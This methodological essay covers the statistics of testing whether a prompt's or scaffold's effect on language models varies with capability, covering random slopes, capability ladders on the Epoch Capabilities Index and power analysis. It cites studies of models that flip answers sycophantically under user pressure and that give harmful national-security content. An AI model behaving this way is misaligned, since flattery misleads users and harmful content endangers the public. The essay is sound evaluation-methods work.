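The results therefore provide strong evidence that scaffold effects differ among these five models. That is enough to support Starace's practical advice that a scaffold which helps one model may not help another. Determining whether family, capability or something else explains the difference would require a study with more models.

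### Some models or most models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) report their findings for individual models separately from their findings across models. They sent 14 models requests for dangerous information about national security and public safety, in English or Korean, with the scenario set in the United States or South Korea. They scored each model on how much harmful content its answers contained, weighted by severity.

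Switching from English to Korean lowered the score. Lee and colleagues then asked whether the drop is smaller when the scenario is also set in Korea. This interaction is between two features of the prompt, so it doesn't involve capability, and each model provides its own estimate of it.

In three models, the drop was smaller in the Korean setting, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. After correcting for 14 such tests, the difference remained significant for K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points). These tests treat the prompts as the sample, so each result is about a single model.

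To test whether the claim holds for models in general, Lee and colleagues counted how many of the 14 differences were positive and found 10. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time. They therefore describe the interaction as specific to a few models.

The 14 models are enough to show the language effect itself with the same sign test. The score was lower in Korean for 13 of 14 models in the American setting (p = 0.002) and for 12 of 14 in the Korean setting (p = 0.01). Only the interaction remains uncertain, as we would expect if it is smaller than the language effect.

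The sign test ignores the size of each difference and needs at least 12 positive results out of 14 for significance. If 71% of all models had a positive interaction, the share Lee and colleagues found, a study of 14 models would detect this only about 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 40 models. So a general tendency remains quite possible, but the evidence supports only the claim about K-EXAONE and Kanana 2.

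### When the analysis counts prompts as models

Most researchers analyse this kind of data with a mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random terms. A random intercept for prompts allows some prompts to be harder than others. A random intercept for language models allows each one to have its own average level of the outcome, for example to be more sycophantic than its capability would predict. A random slope for language models allows the treatment effect to differ between them.

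If the mixed model has no term for differences between language models, the software treats a thousand answers from one model as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about capability. The variance that it reports for the slope then lacks τ:

reported variance of the slope = s²/(K·S²)

actual variance of the slope = (τ² + s²)/(K·S²)

With τ = 8 and s = 3, the ratio of the actual variance to the reported variance is 73/9, or about 8, so the true standard error is nearly three times as large as the one the software reports. If the effect doesn't depend on capability, a test at the 5% level will still give a significant slope about 49% of the time. Running four times as many prompts raises this to 72%, because s shrinks while τ stays the same. With enough prompts, the p-value can become extremely small even when there is no real slope.

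Ariel and Laban (2026) used a mixed model of this kind in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They studied goal displacement, their term for when a chatbot offers comfort instead of the practical help the user asked for. They wrote 230 scenarios and a scoring guide, and scored 4,134 responses from 18 models themselves. Two outside raters, who had no part in writing the guide, scored 191 of these responses and largely agreed with Ariel and Laban's scores. In the 130 scenarios where they expected displacement, the rate ranged from 0% to 37.7%.

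They sorted the models into four tiers and tested whether tier predicts displacement, which gave χ² = 154.29 on 3 degrees of freedom, with p below 10⁻³². Their mixed model has a random intercept for scenarios but none for language models. They explain that each tier contains only three to seven models, so a model intercept would be partly confounded with tier and would make the test "overly conservative". They cross-checked the result with a second method, but it also groups responses by scenario rather than by model, so it has the same weakness.

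With three to seven models per tier, the effect of the tier is confounded with the peculiarities of its members, and the two are hard to distinguish. This makes conclusions about tiers uncertain, and dropping the term only stops the output from reporting that uncertainty. The individual models' rates show how large it is.

| Tier | Displacement rates of the individual models (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
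| Frontier | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 17.0 | 2.7 |
| Mid-tier | 0, 0.8, 2.3, 32.3 | 8.9 |
| Large open-weight | 5.4, 8.5, 13.9, 15.4 | 10.8 |
| Small open-weight | 13.1, 20.0, 37.7 | 23.6 |

The mid-tier average comes almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini, and the frontier average from GPT-4o. Ariel and Laban give a 95% interval of 6.7% to 11.6% for the mid-tier rate, which is reasonable for these four models. An interval for mid-tier models in general, based on the spread among the four, would run from zero to about 34%.

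An analysis of variance on these 18 rates, one per model, gives p ≈ 0.06 for the difference between tiers. A version that uses only the ranks gives p ≈ 0.05. The evidence that looked overwhelming is therefore borderline when the models are the sample.

Their broader conclusion, that displacement falls with capability, is better supported. Ariel and Laban also correlated each model's displacement rate with its score on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences between answers. The rank correlation was −0.71 across the 15 models that had a score (p = 0.003). This test does treat models as the sample, and it measures capability more finely than four tiers do. It is fairly good evidence of a trend in behaviour and the better result to cite.

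Average effects have the same problem. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model that has just given a series of "yes" or "no" verdicts judges the next item differently. Across 12 models, the conversation history moved verdicts towards "no" by about 5 points on average. The p-value, below 10⁻⁵³, assumes that the 8,387 measurements are independent.

Temkit treated the measurements as non-independent and estimated how many independent measurements they were equivalent to. The usual formula divides the total number of measurements by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of measurements in each group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. The ICC was 0.066 for test items and 0.026 for models. Temkit used the larger value, which gave about 870 independent measurements.

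The 8,387 measurements come from 63 items and only 12 models, so each item has about 133 measurements and each model about 700. The formula gives an effective sample size of about 440 for the models, half the figure for the items, because each model has so many more measurements than each item. A small correlation within models can thus reduce the effective sample size more than a larger one within items.

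We can also test the average on the models. The standardized effects for eleven of them (all except DeepSeek's) average −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The average is 3.0 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.01). The effect is probably real, but the evidence that it holds for models in general is much weaker than 10⁻⁵³ suggests.

### Letting each model have its own effect

A random intercept would fix the tier test, which compares the models' general levels of a behaviour, but testing whether a treatment's effect depends on capability also requires a random slope for the treatment. In the invented example, models E and F have similar capability scores, 120 and 125, but the prompt reduces sycophancy by 33 points in E and 12 points in F. Random intercepts would allow for E being more sycophantic than F without the prompt, but the regression would still assume that the prompt's effects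 on the two models differ only because of their capability. Without the random slope, the standard error doesn't include τ.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) included such slopes in *PowerBench*. They collected 495,936 responses from 24 models to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and to control requests that shift no power but that models might also refuse. They state in their methods section that they treat the models as a sample. Whenever they vary something within each model, such as the identity of the user, their mixed models allow its effect to differ between language models.

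Claiming to be an AI agent, rather than mentioning no identity, roughly doubled the odds that a model refused a user's power-shifting request. To find out whether this effect depends on capability, Martorell and colleagues ran all 24 models on two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and averaged each model's two accuracies. The resulting capability index ranges from 46.5 to 77.4.

The effect grew with capability. For each standard deviation of the index (about 8 points), the ratio between the odds of refusing an AI agent and the odds of refusing an unidentified user rose by a factor of 1.20. This takes the ratio from about 1.6 in the weakest model to about 3.1 in the strongest.

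The p-value for this slope was 0.010 after a correction for two tests, so the uncorrected value was about 0.005, and the slope was about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Martorell and colleagues used a test that assumes a large sample. With 24 models, a slope has 22 degrees of freedom, and a t test would give an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01 instead of 0.005. The difference is small because 24 models are a fair number. With five models, a slope 2.8 standard errors from zero would have a p-value of 0.07 in a t test.

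In the control requests, the odds ratio grew by a factor of only 1.04 per standard deviation, which is not significant. Martorell and colleagues tested whether this slope differs from the one in the power-shifting condition and got p = 0.094, so they don't conclude that capable models distrust AI agents specifically where power is at stake. They add that the power-shifting condition has three times as many prompts as the control, which makes significance easier to reach there.

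Random terms also make some large differences non-significant. The odds of refusing a power-shifting request were 2.3 times as high in the 12 Chinese models as in the 12 American ones. The comparison includes 13,824 responses, but the p-value is 0.067 with a random intercept for each model. Models from the same country differ so much in how often they refuse that a difference this large between two groups of 12 could be due to chance.

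The results on language show that an effect can be large in individual models but almost absent on average. Martorell and colleagues sent the same requests in eight languages. Most models refused noticeably more often in some languages than in others, by more than chance would explain. But the models' rankings of the languages were almost unrelated, so the average refusal rates of the eight languages differed by at most 5 points. A researcher who tested a single model with many thousands of prompts could have found a highly significant language effect that wouldn't help predict which languages another model refuses more often in.

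With few models, software that fits random slopes often fails to find a stable solution or estimates the variation between models as exactly zero. When the estimate is zero, the test goes back to treating the prompts as the sample, even though the formula in the paper looks correct. Martorell and colleagues had some fits of this kind, mostly for the control requests and for requests in which the user gains power at nobody's expense. They kept these fits and plan to flag them in the tables they release.

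A simpler analysis avoids the problem. The researcher computes one effect per model, fits a line relating the K effects to capability, and tests its slope on K − 2 degrees of freedom. The scatter of the effects around the line includes both τ and s, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate them separately. If some models have much larger sampling errors than others, the fit should give those models less weight, but with similar numbers of prompts per model, an unweighted fit loses little precision.

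Neither method can correct for an unrepresentative set of models. Martorell and colleagues chose models that let them switch reasoning off, and they caution that these 24 may not represent current or future ones. The standard error describes only how much the slope would vary if they had chosen other models of the same kind.

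## How widely the models must differ in capability

The slope's standard error, √((τ² + s²)/(K·S²)), is inversely proportional to the capability spread S, but only to the square root of the number of models K. Doubling the spread therefore reduces the standard error as much as using four times as many models. To detect a given slope with the same power, a set of models spanning 10 points of capability must be 16 times as large as one spanning 40 points with the same pattern of spacing.

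Suppose a prompt's effect falls by 2 points for every 10-point increase in capability. The effect then falls by 8 points from the bottom to the top of the wide ladder, but by only 2 points on the narrow one. The models scatter equally around the trend line on both ladders, so the smaller change is much harder to detect.

### Three ladders on one index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing results from models tested on several benchmarks, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

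Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 cover about 200 models. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2, and Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later and scores 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The table compares three ladders of twelve models from these data. The first has the twelve highest-scoring models released between June and August 2026. The second has only models from 2026 but includes weak ones, such as Gemma 4 31B. The third runs from GPT-4 through DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5. The models in the second and third ladders are almost evenly spaced. As before, τ is 8 points and s is 3.

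| Ladder of twelve models | ECI scores | S | Standard error of the slope (per 10 points of capability) | Models needed to match the third ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models of summer 2026 | 155.2 to 162.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 253 |
| Weak and strong models of 2026 | 142.4 to 162.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 38 |
| March 2023 to July 2026 | 126.2 to 162.5 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 12 |

On the first ladder, the 95% confidence interval extends 22 points to either side of the estimated slope. A prompt that reduces sycophancy by 20 points on average could lose most of its effect between the bottom and top of this ladder, or gain almost as much, without the study detecting it. On the third ladder, the interval still extends about 5 points to either side, so the study would probably not detect a loss of 2 points per 10 points of capability.

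The wide ladder gives a better estimate for frontier models only if the slope is about the same at all capability levels, so researchers who care only about the frontier may reasonably object to including GPT-4. But twelve frontier models give too little power to detect a slope unless the effect changes extremely fast with capability. The second ladder seems a good compromise, because it leaves out the oldest models and still has a standard error well under half that of the first.

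We can also use ECI scores to check how much a published study could have shown about capability. The five models on which Starace compared scaffolds have scores of 143.0 (Claude Haiku 4.5), 152.2, 154.6, 155.9 and 158.7, which gives an S of 5.4. On the harder tasks, the multi-agent scaffold's advantage over ReAct falls by 7 points for each 10-point increase in ECI. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 25, so the data are compatible with the advantage either shrinking or growing substantially as capability increases.

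Haiku alone contributes 68% of the sum of squared distances from the mean in that study. Without Haiku, the standard error would be 2.6 times as large for the same scatter. The slope depends mostly on how Haiku compares with the other four models, so anything peculiar to Haiku would look like an effect of capability.

A researcher can also widen a ladder by adding new models as they are released. Epoch finds that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. If that rate continues, a researcher who keeps the prompts and scoring fixed and adds the best new models will double a 14-point ladder within a year.

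### Half the models at each end, or evenly spaced

The spread also depends on where the models lie between the weakest and the strongest. Let R be the capability range, from the bottom of the ladder to the top, and let v = √(τ² + s²) be the standard deviation of the effects around the line. The change in the effect from bottom to top is β × R, so its standard error is R times that of the slope:

standard error of the bottom-to-top change = R·v/(√K·S)

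standard error of the average effect = v/√K

If half the models are at each end, every model is R/2 from the mean, so S = R/2. The standard error of the bottom-to-top change is then 2v/√K, twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting a change as large as the average effect therefore takes 4 times as many models, the same factor as in the two-by-two design.

For K evenly spaced models, the gap between neighbours is R/(K − 1). The variance of the whole numbers from 1 to K is (K² − 1)/12, so:

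S² = R²/(K − 1)² × (K² − 1)/12 = R²(K + 1)/(12(K − 1))

variance of the bottom-to-top change = R²·v²/(K·S²) = (v²/K) × 12(K − 1)/(K + 1)

The last fraction is the factor by which the required number of models rises, where K is the number of models in the larger study. It is 4 when K is 2, 8 when K is 5 and about 10 when K is 12, and it approaches 12 as K grows. If five models are enough to detect the average effect, detecting an equally large bottom-to-top change takes 20 models in the two-end design and 58 in an evenly spaced one (ignoring the slightly higher significance threshold in small samples). Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many models as that, so the factors become 16 and nearly 48.

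The factor is even higher if the models cluster in the middle of the range. If their capabilities follow a bell-shaped distribution whose ends lie two standard deviations from the mean, S is R/4 and the factor is 16. Models chosen for convenience may well be distributed this way.

The top and bottom of the capability range don't need equal numbers of models. With a share p of the models at the bottom and the rest at the top, S² is p(1 − p)R². A set of three weak models and nine strong ones is 75% as efficient as six of each, so it needs a third more models for the same precision. With one weak model and eleven strong ones, efficiency drops to 31%, and the slope depends heavily on one model, as with Haiku.

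When models are evenly spaced in capability, comparing the weaker half with the stronger half has less power than using only models at the two ends, because the average effects in the two halves differ by only about half as much as the effects in the weakest and strongest models. With twelve models, testing that difference takes about 13 times the sample needed to test the average effect, compared with 10 times for a fitted slope.

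### Experiments and field studies

Psychologists had a similar problem decades ago. Those who ran experiments often found interactions, while those who studied people outside the laboratory rarely did, even when theory strongly predicted them. McClelland and Judd (1993) showed in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects* that much of this gap comes from differences in how the variables are distributed in the two kinds of study.

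One simulation compared experiments with field studies, giving each study 100 observations, the same true interaction and the same amount of noise. The two interacting variables took only their extreme values in the experiments and followed a bell curve over the same range in the field studies. The interaction was significant in 74% of the experiments and 9% of the field studies. A field study would have needed about 1,900 observations to estimate the interaction as precisely as an experiment with 100.

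A model ladder lies between these two cases. The treatment is either on or off, as in an experiment, so only the distribution of capability reduces precision. Making the treatment on or off in the simulated field study raises its efficiency from about 5% to about 24%, and its power from 9% to a little over 20%. The researcher also knows the capability scores before choosing the models, and so can include more models with extreme scores, which someone studying adolescents usually can't do with participants.

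McClelland and Judd also consider whether researchers should deliberately sample extreme cases. Doing so makes the estimated slope more precise and leaves it unbiased, but the statistical model will explain a larger share of the variation than it would in a random sample, sometimes much larger. They think this matters little when the aim is to find out whether an interaction exists at all, and they note that experimenters routinely sample extremes. Their argument seems right for ladders, especially as there is no obvious population of language models from which to draw a random sample.

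Correlations from different ladders aren't comparable. McClelland and Judd describe a study of 1,646 adolescents in which protective factors weakened the link between risk factors and problem behaviour. The interaction was about as strong as the theory allowed, since the link almost vanished with the most protection. Yet it explained only 1% of the remaining variation, because hardly any adolescents had high values on both variables. With an optimal distribution, the same interaction would have explained about 22%, and 65 adolescents would have given the same precision as the 1,646 did.

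On the widest ladder in the table, a slope of −2 points per 10 points of ECI gives an expected correlation of −0.26 between capability and the effect. On the narrowest, the same slope gives −0.06. A reader who compares these correlations might wrongly conclude that capability matters less among frontier models, so the slope per unit of capability is the better number to report.

### What the two-end design can't show

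The two-end design is the most efficient way to estimate a straight line, but it can't show whether the relationship is straight. A prompt might work equally well on all models up to a score of 150 and then quickly lose its effect, but a researcher with models only at the ends would report a gentle decline. If the effect instead rose and then fell, so that it was the same at both ends, the researcher would report no dependence on capability.

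An effect could realistically appear only above some threshold of capability. When Wei and colleagues tested a training method on false sums, it failed only on the smallest PaLM model, but a straight line from the smallest model to the largest would suggest steady improvement across the sizes in between.

Detecting a curved relationship between capability and the effect requires models of intermediate capability. McClelland and Judd calculate how efficiently several distributions detect a curve, relative to the best one, which puts a quarter of the cases at each end and half in the middle. The next table lists these efficiencies, along with the same distributions' efficiencies for detecting a straight slope and the factor relative to the average effect.

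| Placement of the models | Factor for a bottom-to-top change as large as the average effect | Efficiency for a slope | Efficiency for a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| A third at each end, a third in the middle | 6 | 67% | 89% |
| A quarter at each end, half in the middle | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| Equal numbers at five even levels | 8 | 50% | 70% |
| Evenly spread over the whole range | 12 | 33% | 36% |

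Three groups of equal size seem the best choice for most studies. They need 50% more models than the two-end design to estimate the slope with the same precision, but they are nearly as good as possible at detecting a curve. Three groups can also show that the effect changes mostly in the upper or lower half of the range, but locating a sharp threshold takes models at many levels.

Dropping models from an existing ladder to approximate a two-end design doesn't help. The slope's standard error depends on K·S², the sum of the models' squared distances from their mean capability. A model exactly at the mean leaves this sum unchanged, and any other model increases it. McClelland and Judd therefore advise researchers to analyse their full sample. Where models fall on the capability scale matters when researchers are deciding which ones to pay for.

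Old and new models also differ in ways other than capability, such as release date and training recipe (see "Why related models count for less than their number"). On the ladder from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, Epoch classifies the three weakest models as non-reasoning and the other nine as reasoning. If reasoning makes a prompt less effective, the prompt's effect would drop between the third and fourth models, and the fitted line would slope downwards. A two-end design with models from 2023 and 2026 couldn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability at all.

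One remedy is to compare models of different capability that were released together. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5.4 within two weeks in March 2026, with ECI scores from 146.3 for the Nano version to 158.6 for the Pro version. This 12-point range is wider than the full range among the strongest models of summer 2026, but four versions of one model provide much less information than four unrelated models.

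Researchers who train their own models can cover a wider range of capability. The ladder of models that Bhagia and colleagues trained spans about a 450-fold range of training compute. Training models this way removes most of the confounding, but the models are so small that estimating the slope at the frontier requires extrapolating very far.

### Errors in the capability score

The calculations so far have treated the capability scores as exact. Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval for most models, and the widths imply a standard error of between 1 and 2 points for most recent models and nearly 3 points for GPT-4. The error can be much larger for weak models. LLaMA-7B, an open model from February 2023, has a score of 96.0 with an interval from 85.6 to 103.4, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, but Epoch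 AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that coverage is patchier for smaller models because Epoch prioritizes frontier models.

Errors in the scores spread the dots out horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. How much depends on the reliability of the scores, ρ, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in capability. If S is the spread of true capability and e is the typical error of a score:

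ρ = S²/(S² + e²)

expected slope = ρ × true slope

The scores vary more than true capability does, with a standard deviation of S/√ρ instead of S. This multiplies the standard error of the slope by √ρ, but the slope itself shrinks more, to ρ times what it would be with perfect scores. The slope is therefore only √ρ times as many standard errors from zero, and a study needs about 1/ρ times as many models to have the same power.

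With an error of 2 points, reliability is 0.97 if S is 12, so the researcher needs 3% more models than if the scores had no error. If S is 3, reliability falls to 0.69 and the researcher needs 44% more. A narrow range of capability therefore makes both the slope harder to estimate and the scores less reliable.

For the strongest models of summer 2026, Epoch's intervals imply an average error of about 1.5 points and a reliability of about 0.64, if the errors are independent. A true slope of −2 would then appear as about −1.3 on average. For the ladder from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, reliability is about 0.98. The earlier comparison between these ladders used the spread of the published scores, which includes the errors. Correcting for this raises the number of frontier models needed to match the wide ladder from 253 to roughly 580. (This may be somewhat too pessimistic, because part of the error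 is probably shared by all strong models, and a shared error moves the dots sideways together without flattening the line.)

Dividing the estimated slope by ρ corrects the flattening on average, but it doesn't restore the lost power, because the standard error has to be divided by ρ too.

Sorting models into tiers such as "small" and "frontier" makes the problem worse. McClelland and Judd warn that cruder categories only add measurement error, since putting a case into an extreme category doesn't make it extreme. They also cite work showing that splitting two variables at their medians can produce spurious interactions.

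### Which capability the index measures

The confidence intervals don't cover every kind of error. Some of Epoch's data come from developers' own reports, which may include only flattering results. Epoch tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards. Developers can also optimise their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If a ladder has open-weight models at the bottom and proprietary ones at the top, the gap in capability between them may be larger than the scores suggest, which would make the estimated slope too steep.

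A single score also doesn't show differences between domains. GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 166, but Lee reports 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software engineering, so it ranks below Astra overall but above it in software engineering. Differences of 2 to 4 points hardly matter on a ladder that covers 36 points, but on a ladder of frontier models they are as large as S. If the treatment is a coding scaffold, the software engineering score is probably the better moderator, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the effects.

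Scores also change when Epoch adds data, because it estimates them all together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 in Lee's comparison later that month. Researchers should therefore take all scores for a ladder from the same edition of the data and state its date.

The scale of the index also affects the shape of the relationship. Epoch intends the ECI to be linear, so that a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other measures of capability aren't linear in ECI. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. An effect that falls steadily with ECI would therefore fall steeply and then level off if plotted against the time horizon. The choice of scale matters even more for parameter counts. PaLM's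 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale the largest model accounts for two-thirds of the sum of squared distances from the mean.

Researchers can check a result by repeating the analysis with another index. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available ones, then used Chatbot Arena's Elo rating and Artificial Analysis's intelligence index as checks.

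High agreement between two indices over a wide range is weak evidence that either one can rank frontier models. If both have independent errors of 2 points, they will correlate at 0.97 on a ladder with an S of 12 and at 0.69 on one with an S of 3. The relevant correlation is therefore the one among the models on the ladder. Even that correlation can overstate the indices' accuracy if they share errors, for example because both use the same benchmarks.

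Gringras and Salahshoor's main finding is that the median paper they analyzed tested models 10.5 ECI points below the best one available at the time, and that this gap grew by about 4 points a year. Many of the papers don't give an evaluation date, and among the 746 that do, the median gap was only 3.5 points. With either figure, the top of a ladder of commonly tested models would be below the frontier, so the slope would have to be extrapolated to reach the frontier even on the day of the study.

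### When the outcome is already a difference

In a persuasion experiment, some participants read a message from a language model or talk with one, while a control group does neither. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' attitudes afterwards. The claim that more capable models are more persuasive is therefore about an interaction between treatment and capability, even though a plot of persuasion against capability looks like an ordinary trend.

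In a hypothetical study, researchers measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points between people. They test twelve models on 500 people each and compare them all with one control group of 2,000. The between-model variation is 2 points.

The error in one model's average is 25/√500, or 1.1 points. The control group adds an error of 0.6 points, but all twelve models share it, so it doesn't affect the slope. The standard deviation around the line is √(2² + 1.1²), or 2.3 points.

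If persuasion rises by 1.5 points for every 10 points of ECI, a study with 8,000 participants and models ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would estimate this slope with a standard error of 0.6, putting it about 2.6 standard errors from zero. A study of the same size using only the strongest models of summer 2026, which span a narrower range of capability, would have a standard error of 2.7, nearly twice the slope. Even with unlimited participants, the second study's standard error would only fall to 2.3.

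## How many models the test needs

The number of models the test needs depends on their spacing in capability and on three numbers: the smallest change in the effect that would matter, the variation in the effect between models of equal capability (τ), and the sampling error in each model's effect (s). A researcher has to settle these three numbers before planning a ladder of models.

### One design worked through

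Suppose a prompt reduces sycophancy by 10 points on average, τ is 8 points and s is 3. The researcher wants 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation v of √(64 + 9), or 8.5 points.

For 80% power in a large sample, the average effect has to lie 2.8 standard errors (v/√K) from zero, so:

K = 2.8² × v²/10² = 7.84 × 73/100 = 5.7

Testing the average effect takes eight models, two more than this suggests, because the researcher also has to estimate v from the same models. With six models, the average must lie 2.57 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. An exact calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how the ratio of an estimate to its estimated standard error varies when the true effect isn't zero. It gives a power of about 73% with seven models and 81% with eight.

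The same calculation for the change between the weakest and the strongest model, with K − 2 degrees of freedom, gives these numbers:

| Change along the ladder | Effect on the weakest and strongest model | Half the models at each end | A third at each end, a third in the middle | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 and 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 points | 15 and 5 | 26 | 39 | 69 |
| 5 points | 12.5 and 7.5 | 94 | 141 | about 275 |

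Detecting that a prompt loses two-thirds of its effect between the bottom and the top of the ladder therefore takes 26 models at the two ends, or 69 evenly spaced ones. These are somewhat less than 4 and 12 times the eight models needed to detect the average effect, because the higher threshold in small samples mostly affects the eight-model study.

Reliably detecting a 5-point change with an evenly spaced ladder would take more models than the roughly 200 that Epoch has scored. All the numbers in the table also assume that the models are unrelated, so they are too low for most real ladders (see "Why related models count for less than their number").

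The number of models required depends heavily on τ. Detecting a 10-point change on an evenly spaced ladder requires 24 models if τ is 4 points, 69 if τ is 8 and 145 if τ is 12. When τ is 8, using an unlimited number of prompts would only reduce the requirement from 69 models to 61.

A test using the twelve models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 has only about 21% power to detect a 10-point change in the effect across their capability range.

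A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer models than a two-sided test. It looks for a change in one direction, such as a weakening of the prompt's effect, so the threshold in a large sample is 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. The true value must then be 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8, which multiplies the number of models needed by (2.5/2.8)², or about 0.8. In the worked design, the number needed to detect a 10-point change falls from 26 to 20 with models at the two ends and from 69 to 54 with evenly spaced models.

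The researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the data, and then can't claim a significant slope in the other direction, however steep it is. This seems acceptable for a laboratory that only wants to know whether a mitigation is fading, but it doesn't suit a study that asks whether the effect grows or shrinks.

### Why tiny ladders report near-perfect correlations

Many papers report the correlation between capability and the effect instead of a slope. The expected correlation depends on the slope, the capability spread and the scatter:

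r = β × S/√(β² × S² + v²)

In the worked design, a 10-point change gives a correlation of about 0.50 when the models are at the two ends and 0.32 when they are evenly spaced. The next table shows how many models a two-sided test needs for 80% power.

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

These numbers come from a standard approximation by R. A. Fisher, which treats the capability scores as a random sample. A researcher who fixes the scores in advance needs slightly fewer models, for example 26 instead of 29 for a correlation of 0.5.

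Seven models are enough if capability explains about 80% of the variation in the effect. Researchers rarely have good reason to expect this, because it would leave only about 20% for sampling error and differences in training data and developer.

The smallest observed correlation that reaches significance is t/√(t² + K − 2), where t is the threshold in standard errors.

| Models | Threshold (standard errors) | Smallest significant correlation | Variation the line must explain |
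|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.88 | 77% |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 20 | 2.10 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 24 | 2.07 | 0.40 | 16% |

With five models, a study finds either a near-perfect correlation or nothing significant. On an evenly spaced ladder of five models, the 10-point change in the worked design corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.38. The study would get a significant result only about one time in ten, and the correlation it then reported would be at least 0.88. (The estimated slope would be exaggerated too, as with any significant result from a study with low power.)

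A high correlation across a few models can be weaker evidence than a moderate correlation across many. For example, a correlation of 0.85 across five models has a p-value of 0.07, while one of 0.50 across 24 models has a p-value of 0.01.

Rank correlations have a stricter limit. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of these give a perfect correlation with capability, one positive and one negative. Even a perfect correlation therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08, so a rank correlation across four models can never be significant at the 0.05 level. With five models, only a perfect correlation is significant.

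In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of models, giving 79 models from 18 providers the same 80 creative tasks. They scored each answer for invention that the prompt allowed and invention that it didn't, then correlated the two kinds of score across models. They weren't testing whether an effect depends on capability, but each model contributes one data point to each correlation, so the power calculation is much the same.

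They ran 10,000 simulations and found that 79 models give 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.31. That many models would be just about enough to detect the 10-point change on an evenly spaced ladder, but far too few to detect the 5-point change, where the expected correlation is 0.17.

Tang and colleagues also calculated how testing many correlations at once changes the smallest correlation they could detect. Each of their analyses contains 63 correlations, and dividing the 5% threshold by 63 raises the smallest detectable correlation to 0.45. Detecting a correlation of 0.31 at that stricter threshold would take about 175 models, by Fisher's approximation. The same problem arises when a researcher tests one treatment on many outcomes, or many treatments on one ladder.

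They found no clear difference on either score between the 21 models they classed as frontier and the other 58. A simple comparison of groups this size has 80% power only if the groups differ by at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The classification also depends on release date and product position, and it puts GPT-4.1 nano in the frontier group but not o3. The result is therefore only weak evidence that capability doesn't matter.

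### Six models and a claim about capability

A sycophancy study from August 2026 shows how different the answers to the two questions can be in the same data. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fabricated, and asked which kind each one was. In one condition, the user then told the model it was wrong, asserted the opposite answer and asked it to reconsider.

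Jittham's main measure is the share of reviews that a model labels genuine. In the table below, the effect of the pressure is the increase in this share, and accuracy is the share of reviews that the model labels correctly without pressure.

| Model | Accuracy without pressure | Called genuine without pressure | Called genuine under pressure | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.5% | 50.5% | 61.5% | 11 |
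| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 30.5% | 42.5% | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 64.5% | 78.5% | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 15 |

The effects in the six models average 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The standard error of the average is therefore 1.6 points, and the average is 7.1 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.001). Six models are enough here because their effects are similar.

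The abstract also claims that "More capable models show larger amplification effects". We can test this by fitting a line that relates the effect to accuracy without pressure. Accuracy is only a rough proxy for capability, since it comes from one difficult task and has a standard error of about 3.5 points with 200 reviews. But it is available for all six models, and Jittham doesn't report a better measure.

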